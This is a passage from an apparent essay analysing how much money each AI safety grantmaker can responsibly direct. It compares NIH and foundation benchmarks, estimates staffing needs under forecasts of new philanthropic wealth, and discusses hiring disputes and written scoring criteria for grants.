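| Wellcome, 2024/25, if 200 people run grants | 4 | $9 million | $1.6 million |
| Gates Foundation, 2025, if 800 people run grants | Unknown | $7 million | $2.5 million |
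| Packard Foundation, 2025 | About 14 | $6 million | $2.3 million |
| Coefficient's AI teams, 2025 | 5 | $10 million | $5 million |
| Coefficient's AI teams, 2026 | 4 to 7 | $23 million | $13 million |

Coefficient has not published its number of grants for 2026, so the range of four to seven grants per person is an estimate. Its public lists had 88 AI grants worth $287 million by November 1, an average of $3.3 million. The lists leave out the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which would raise the average to $5.8 million. For the 43 people, $1 billion would pay for about 307 grants at the lower average, or seven each, and about 173 at the higher average, or four each.

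Coefficient and NIH are close on every measure in the table except the number of awards, but this only weakly supports the $21 million benchmark. Coefficient's figure more than doubled in a year, so the similarity may be temporary. The jobs also differ, since reviewers and institute directors choose the grants at NIH, while Coefficient's grantmakers find, investigate and recommend grants.

Officers at private foundations do a job more like Coefficient's, and they direct about $6 million to $9 million each. If Packard or Gates is the better model, an AI safety grantmaker would probably handle less than half as much as an NIH officer. But the foundations' figures also reflect a choice to make smaller grants or hire more people, and two of the three figures depend on guesses about job titles.

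A young funder also looks more active when measured by commitments than by payments. Manifund notes that the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs by September 2026 but had paid out only about $200 million. Its staff had done most of the work of choosing those grants but little of the oversight.

### Custom or capacity

Staffing ratios reflect what funders are used to. According to GAO, the NIH average combines institutes that planned their staffing, such as the National Institute on Aging, with others that apparently did not, such as the National Cancer Institute. The Gates Foundation set its future staffing by capping operating costs at a share of its budget. That cap limits overhead and doesn't show how much an officer can handle.

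The ratios could be too high or too low. Officials at two NIH institutes and its central policy office described workload as a challenge, which suggests there is little spare capacity. But some of the foundation officers rated highest by their grantees had nearly 100 active grants, and each investigator on Coefficient's technical team directed about 67 grants in 2025, six times the NIH rate.

Still, the NIH ratio deserves some weight. NIH hired officials almost as fast as its awards grew, so more than a thousand people have worked at about the same load for a decade. That load is at least sustainable with NIH's level of support, and a new funder that copies it is unlikely to exhaust its staff.

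Simple arithmetic suggests that $21 million per grantmaker may be too heavy a load. Suppose a grantmaker's salary, benefits and office costs total $300,000 a year. Hiring a second person to share the portfolio would then cost 1.4 percent of the grant money. If the extra attention made the grants even 2 percent more valuable, for instance by catching one bad grant in 50, the hire would be worth the cost. At $100 million per grantmaker, the grants would need to become only 0.3 percent more valuable to cover the cost.

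This argument assumes that the funder can find a second person as good as the first, and that this person wouldn't do more good elsewhere. Both assumptions are weaker in AI safety than at NIH. People who want more AI safety grantmakers and people who doubt the need disagree mainly about these two assumptions.

### Adjusting for what differs

An NIH official who works 1,800 hours a year and takes on 11 new awards spends about 164 hours per new award. That covers the whole job, including oversight in later years and advice to applicants who never win a grant. An AI safety grantmaker has extra tasks, which add hours per award and so reduce the number of awards they can make each year.

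**Few outside reviewers.** NIH's reviewers do about 0.8 full-time years of work for every program official. A grantmaker working alone would not reproduce all of that, but would at least have to read each proposal closely. NSF's reviewers report spending seven hours on a review. At that rate, reading proposals adds seven hours per grant if the funder invites its applicants, since there may be only one proposal per grant. It adds 28 hours at NSF's success rate, with four proposals per grant, and 56 hours at NIH's 2025 rate of 13 percent, with about eight.

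**Active grantmaking.** Finding a founder can take far longer than judging a proposal. According to 80,000 Hours, one grantmaker traveled to another country to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organization. Nobody has published an average, so this estimate assumes a month of work, or 150 hours, for each organization a grantmaker helps create. That adds an average of 15 hours per grant if one grant in ten involves such work, 38 if one in four does, and 75 if half do.

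NIH's grants managers spend about 14 hours a year on each award, or roughly 50 hours over its life. Coefficient has a grants team for this work, so its grantmakers may spend almost no time on it. Someone who runs a fund alone must do the paperwork or pay another organization to do it.

**New organizations.** A new nonprofit may lack the accountants, lawyers and record with other funders that a university has, so the grantmaker has to check its finances and often help build the organization. Alex Lawsen, a senior program officer at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that he had done a fair amount of headhunting for grantees, especially for board members. If each new organization takes an extra 40 hours, the average award takes 4, 10 or 20 more hours when new organizations again receive one in ten, one in four or one in two awards.

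Multi-year commitments raise the dollars per grantmaker, because Coefficient often commits several years of money and a grantmaker gets credit for the full amount at once. The average commitment was $1.8 million in Coefficient's public list for 2025. For 2026 it is either $3.3 million or $5.8 million, depending on whether the three unlisted grants count. NIH's average whole award is $1.9 million.

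| | Heavy work, small grants | Middle | Light work, large grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH hours per new award | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| Reading proposals without reviewers | 56 | 28 | 7 |
| Finding founders | 75 | 38 | 15 |
| Paperwork | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Checking and helping new organizations | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Total hours per new award | 365 | 265 | 190 |
| New awards per year | 4.9 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| Average commitment | $1.8 million | $3.3 million | $5.8 million |
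| Dollars per grantmaker | $9 million | $22 million | $55 million |

In the middle column, the lack of reviewers would cut NIH's dollar figure by about 15 percent, active grantmaking by 19 percent, paperwork by 13 percent and new organizations by 6 percent if each applied alone. Together they cut it by 38 percent, and the larger commitments then raise it by about 70 percent. These two effects happen to nearly cancel, so the middle estimate is close to NIH's $21 million. The low, middle and high estimates are roughly $10 million, $21 million and $50 million.

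Average grant size affects dollars per grantmaker more than workload does. Moving from the smallest average grant to the largest changes the figure by a factor of 3.2, while moving from the light workload to the heavy one changes it by a factor of 1.9. A grantmaker with the heavy workload and the large grants would direct $28 million, compared with $17 million for one with the light workload and the small grants.

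The high figure is the least reliable. It holds only if a $5.8 million grant takes no longer to investigate than a $1.9 million one. If it takes 50% longer, the $55 million falls to $37 million. The $5.8 million average also depends heavily on one grant, the $160 million for Resolution.

The calculation uses the NIH baseline of 164 hours per grant, which could be far too high. Each investigator on Coefficient's technical team had at most 27 hours for each of 67 grants, yet directed $52 million, with an average grant under $800,000. A team can reach a high dollar figure per investigator by working fast on many small grants or by approving a few very large ones, but only the second method leaves much time per decision.

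### How many grantmakers the money needs

Dividing a budget by dollars per grantmaker gives the number of grantmakers needed to direct it. The table rounds up to whole people and uses NIH's more exact figure of $21.17 million in the second column. The $1.85 billion is roughly what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, and the $6.84 billion comes from a scenario for 2028.

| Yearly commitments | At $10 million each | At $21 million each | At $50 million each | At $100 million each |
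|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 | 48 | 20 | 10 |
| $1.85 billion | 185 | 88 | 37 | 19 |
| $6.84 billion | 684 | 324 | 137 | 69 |
| $10 billion | 1,000 | 473 | 200 | 100 |

The $100 million column goes beyond what the benchmarks support, but Luke Muehlhauser has called that amount plausible for a new grantmaker at Coefficient. With an average grant of $3.3 million, someone directing that much would approve 30 grants a year and have about 60 hours for each, including oversight. A few people could direct that much in a year by making some very large grants, but ten people could not easily direct $1 billion that way while also recruiting founders.

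At $21 million per grantmaker, the 2026 budget requires 88 people. The field probably has about 80 investigators now, assuming it has grown since Julian Hazell's estimate in March. At $50 million each, the field already has twice as many as it needs. Urgent hiring therefore makes sense only if grantmakers should do more work per dollar than they do at $50 million each, or if the budget will grow a lot.

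These counts leave out support staff. Coefficient has about 32 people in support roles for the 43 on its AI teams, and at that ratio 473 grantmakers would need about 350 support staff. Hiring would also take time. If the field had 80 grantmakers now and that number grew by half every year, it would pass 200 in the third year and 473 in the fifth.

A shortage of experienced managers may limit growth before a shortage of applicants does. Muehlhauser wrote that his team has hired generalist grantmakers straight from university or graduate school who moved large sums within 18 months, but that it can take on only so many junior people before it needs more experienced managers. 80,000 Hours says that even entry-level jobs in the field are hard to get and there is no well-developed route into them. It also cautions that a junior grantmaker outside Coefficient probably won't move $30 million a year,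 but might direct a few million. A new fund staffed by juniors would then need at least the headcount in the $10 million column.

### Forecasts of new money

The budget might grow because employees and founders of AI companies have become very rich. Most predictions trace back to a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out 10 percent of that each year would come to about $37 billion, according to the technology news site TNW. 80,000 Hours gives her range as $37 billion to $100 billion a year.

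Other reports of a coming wave mostly repeat this estimate, so they don't make it more certain. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main vehicles for the new money. TNW points out that the $40 billion figure given by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, essentially comes from Ransohoff's model, and that Coefficient expects to benefit from the new money.

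Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026 made part of the wealth easier to measure. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company's charitable commitments were worth about $144 billion at the closing price four days later. The largest piece is a company fund holding 846.8 million shares, worth $74 billion. The rest is stock that employees have pledged and the company's matching shares. Anthropic matches pledges from longer-serving employees three to one and pledges from newer staff one to one.

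The seven founders have also pledged 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled on amounts, recipients or dates. Their lockup, during which they may not sell, can last a year. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Donor-advised funds, which let a donor give now and choose charities later, have no required payout, so shares given to them can stay there indefinitely.

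None of this money is set aside for AI safety. Pollard describes global health and animal welfare nonprofits hoping for a share, and the company fund has no timetable for spending. At the offering price, the company's commitments and the founders' pledges were together worth about $248 billion. A rough calculation assumes donors pay out a tenth of that each year, or $24.8 billion. A 5 percent share for AI safety would then be $1.2 billion, which would take about 60 more grantmakers, each handling $21 million a year. A 20 percent share would be $5 billion and would take about 235.

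*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) presents a scenario meant to narrow the total to AI safety. It starts with the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then reduces them for what the owners can sell, how fast they give and which causes they choose. In the base case, annual AI safety funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays level until 2035. The field could use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 funding well. The backlog of unspent money reaches about $20 billion by 2032, and capacity catches up in 2033.

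The model's starting point looks too low, because it puts total AI safety funding in 2025 at $220 million, when Coefficient alone made $409 million in public grants. AI safety funders expect to commit about twice as much in 2026 as the field could use well in 2028 under the scenario. Either the field is already wasting much of its money or the model underestimates how much the field can absorb. The 2028 jump also results from assuming that both fortunes become available in the same year, and a one-percentage-point change in founder ownership moves the yearly total by $326 million. PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast.

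The idea of a backlog is still useful, because having too few grantmakers could be one cause of it. If donors offered $6.84 billion in 2028 and the field had 180 grantmakers by then, each would have to direct $38 million to commit it all, which is between the middle and high figures. That would be possible if many of the grants were large renewals, but much harder if the money had to go to organizations that do not yet exist.

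Coefficient Giving is already preparing for such a wave. It says money an organization receives now is worth more than money it receives in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan. It has made most of its grants over $20 million for AI and biosecurity in 2026. Larger early grants reduce the later shortage of grantmakers, since renewing a grant to an established organization takes less work per dollar than helping to start a new one. But larger early grants also leave fewer decisions to people who join later.

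### The dispute over hiring

Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, a claim 80,000 Hours repeats in its career guide. He argued that when Coefficient hires one fewer person, the money that person would have moved usually sits in an account for another year, and that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, Coefficient often has nobody else to hire.

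Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organizations able to absorb an extra $10 million each, though he offered them only as a quick illustration. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where temporary evaluators investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars, mostly by noticing which organizations seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, the fund does harm and should stop.

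Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organization might lack money. It may want to rely less on Coefficient. It may have worthwhile uses for the money that fall below Coefficient's standard. It may have found new uses since its last grant, and Coefficient cannot reinvestigate every grantee every few months. It may also be waiting in Coefficient's queue. He added that he sometimes knew things about the fund's grantees that made him less keen on them. He also said the new hires would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which temporary evaluators rarely do.

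The numbers support Alexander on one point. If the fund's evaluators worked for one or two months in 2026, they directed $32 million or more per full-time year, at least as much as Muehlhauser expects a new hire to direct. Giving $10 million each to five known organizations would take a small team a few weeks. A shortage of grantmakers is therefore a poor explanation for why money isn't reaching organizations that everyone already respects.

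Muehlhauser's own list partly supports this. Only two of his four reasons, the effort of reinvestigation and the queue, are about staff time. More grantmakers would not change the other two, which are Coefficient's standard and an organization's wish for other donors. Other participants in the discussion said Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, mostly within the past year.

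But Alexander's choice between easy and hard leaves out the possibility that quick grants to known organizations are easy and finding new organizations is hard. Someone who moves $50 million in a month to five existing groups has done something useful, but cannot do the same thing every month. Fast evaluation can also miss problems. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation in October 2026, three days after publishing it, because of public statements by the recipient that the fund learned of only afterward. With more time per grant, the evaluators might have found the statements before publishing.

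Another objection is that the field has enough grantmakers for its size. One rough count found about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If the average organization has ten people, each grantmaker is responsible for about three organizations, which does not sound like a heavy load. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 is probably too low, and that the relevant number is how many people could be working on AI safety if someone funded them, which would make the job mostly recruitment.

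The $1.85 billion expected in 2026, divided among the field's 1,400 people, is $1.3 million each, even though many of them work at companies or in government and need no grants. Some of the money covers several years, and some pays for computing power. Even so, a field with that much money per worker is probably short of people to fund. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A new grantmaker helps reduce this shortage by bringing in founders and staff from outside the field. One who only reads applications from people already in the field adds much less, and might do more good by joining an organization in the field.

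The benchmarks are therefore misleading as targets. A grantmaker who reaches $50 million by renewing five large grants may add less than one who directs $5 million to three organizations that would not otherwise exist. Dollars per grantmaker works best as a warning, because a funder well above $50 million per person is almost certainly choosing large grants over careful investigation or new organizations, and should have a reason for it.

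### Written criteria

Another proposal would change how grantmakers decide instead of how many there are. The former head of an AI policy advocacy group that several AI safety funders had turned down argued that these funders should copy the written criteria of mainstream grant programs. He had spent five years refereeing grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. Each competition published a scoring sheet in advance. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored what could not be measured, and the rankings were public.

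His rejections from AI safety funders contained no scores and little explanation. He looked up the staff of five large AI safety funders and found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that shaped many of these funders. He argued that without written criteria, grantmakers may favor work that resembles their own background, for example by choosing research over advocacy. Applicants also cannot tell what they need to achieve, so they waste effort on proposals that have no chance.

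He had a stake in the outcome, and his own group's rejection may have been correct, but the problem he describes does not depend on that. Funders that record a single overall score, as the Long-Term Future Fund did on a scale from minus five to plus five, can rank proposals but cannot easily find out which qualities they are rewarding.

The strongest objection to a points system is that AI safety has few outcomes that can be counted the way apartments can. A funder could count papers, citations or meetings with legislators, but applicants would then produce more of them whether or not they helped. The critic proposes adding measures of quality and letting grantmakers overrule the score if they explain why. This works better where the funder sees results within a few years. He admits that AI governance offers very little such feedback, which is why he thinks grantmakers cannot learn from experience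 alone. The weights in a scoring sheet would therefore also be guesses, though writing them down would at least let others dispute them.

Mainstream funders use criteria to narrow the field and leave the final choice to a person, which suggests that formal scores alone can't settle funding decisions. NIH reviewers score every application against set factors, but institute directors now weigh the whole review instead of following a cutoff. NSF officers may pass over a proposal with excellent ratings.

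How much a written scoring sheet raises dollars per grantmaker depends on the kind of grantmaking. 80,000 Hours reports that a single open call can bring in 500 projects. Reading them at seven hours each would take one grantmaker 3,500 hours, or nearly two working years. With a scoring sheet, paid outsiders could do a first reading in perhaps an hour per project and leave the grantmaker the best 100, which would take 700 hours. This would save 2,800 hours of the grantmaker's time and use 500 hours of the outsiders' time. A scoring sheet saves almost nothing when a grantmaker recruits a founder for an organization that does not exist yet, because there are no competing proposals to score.

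The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried a light version of outside review. In 2026 it asked nine organizations, including the Center for AI Safety, to give a positive, negative or abstaining opinion on 30 to 35 disputed grants, according to Manifund. The fund had to correct earlier messages that wrongly implied the panel could approve or veto grants.
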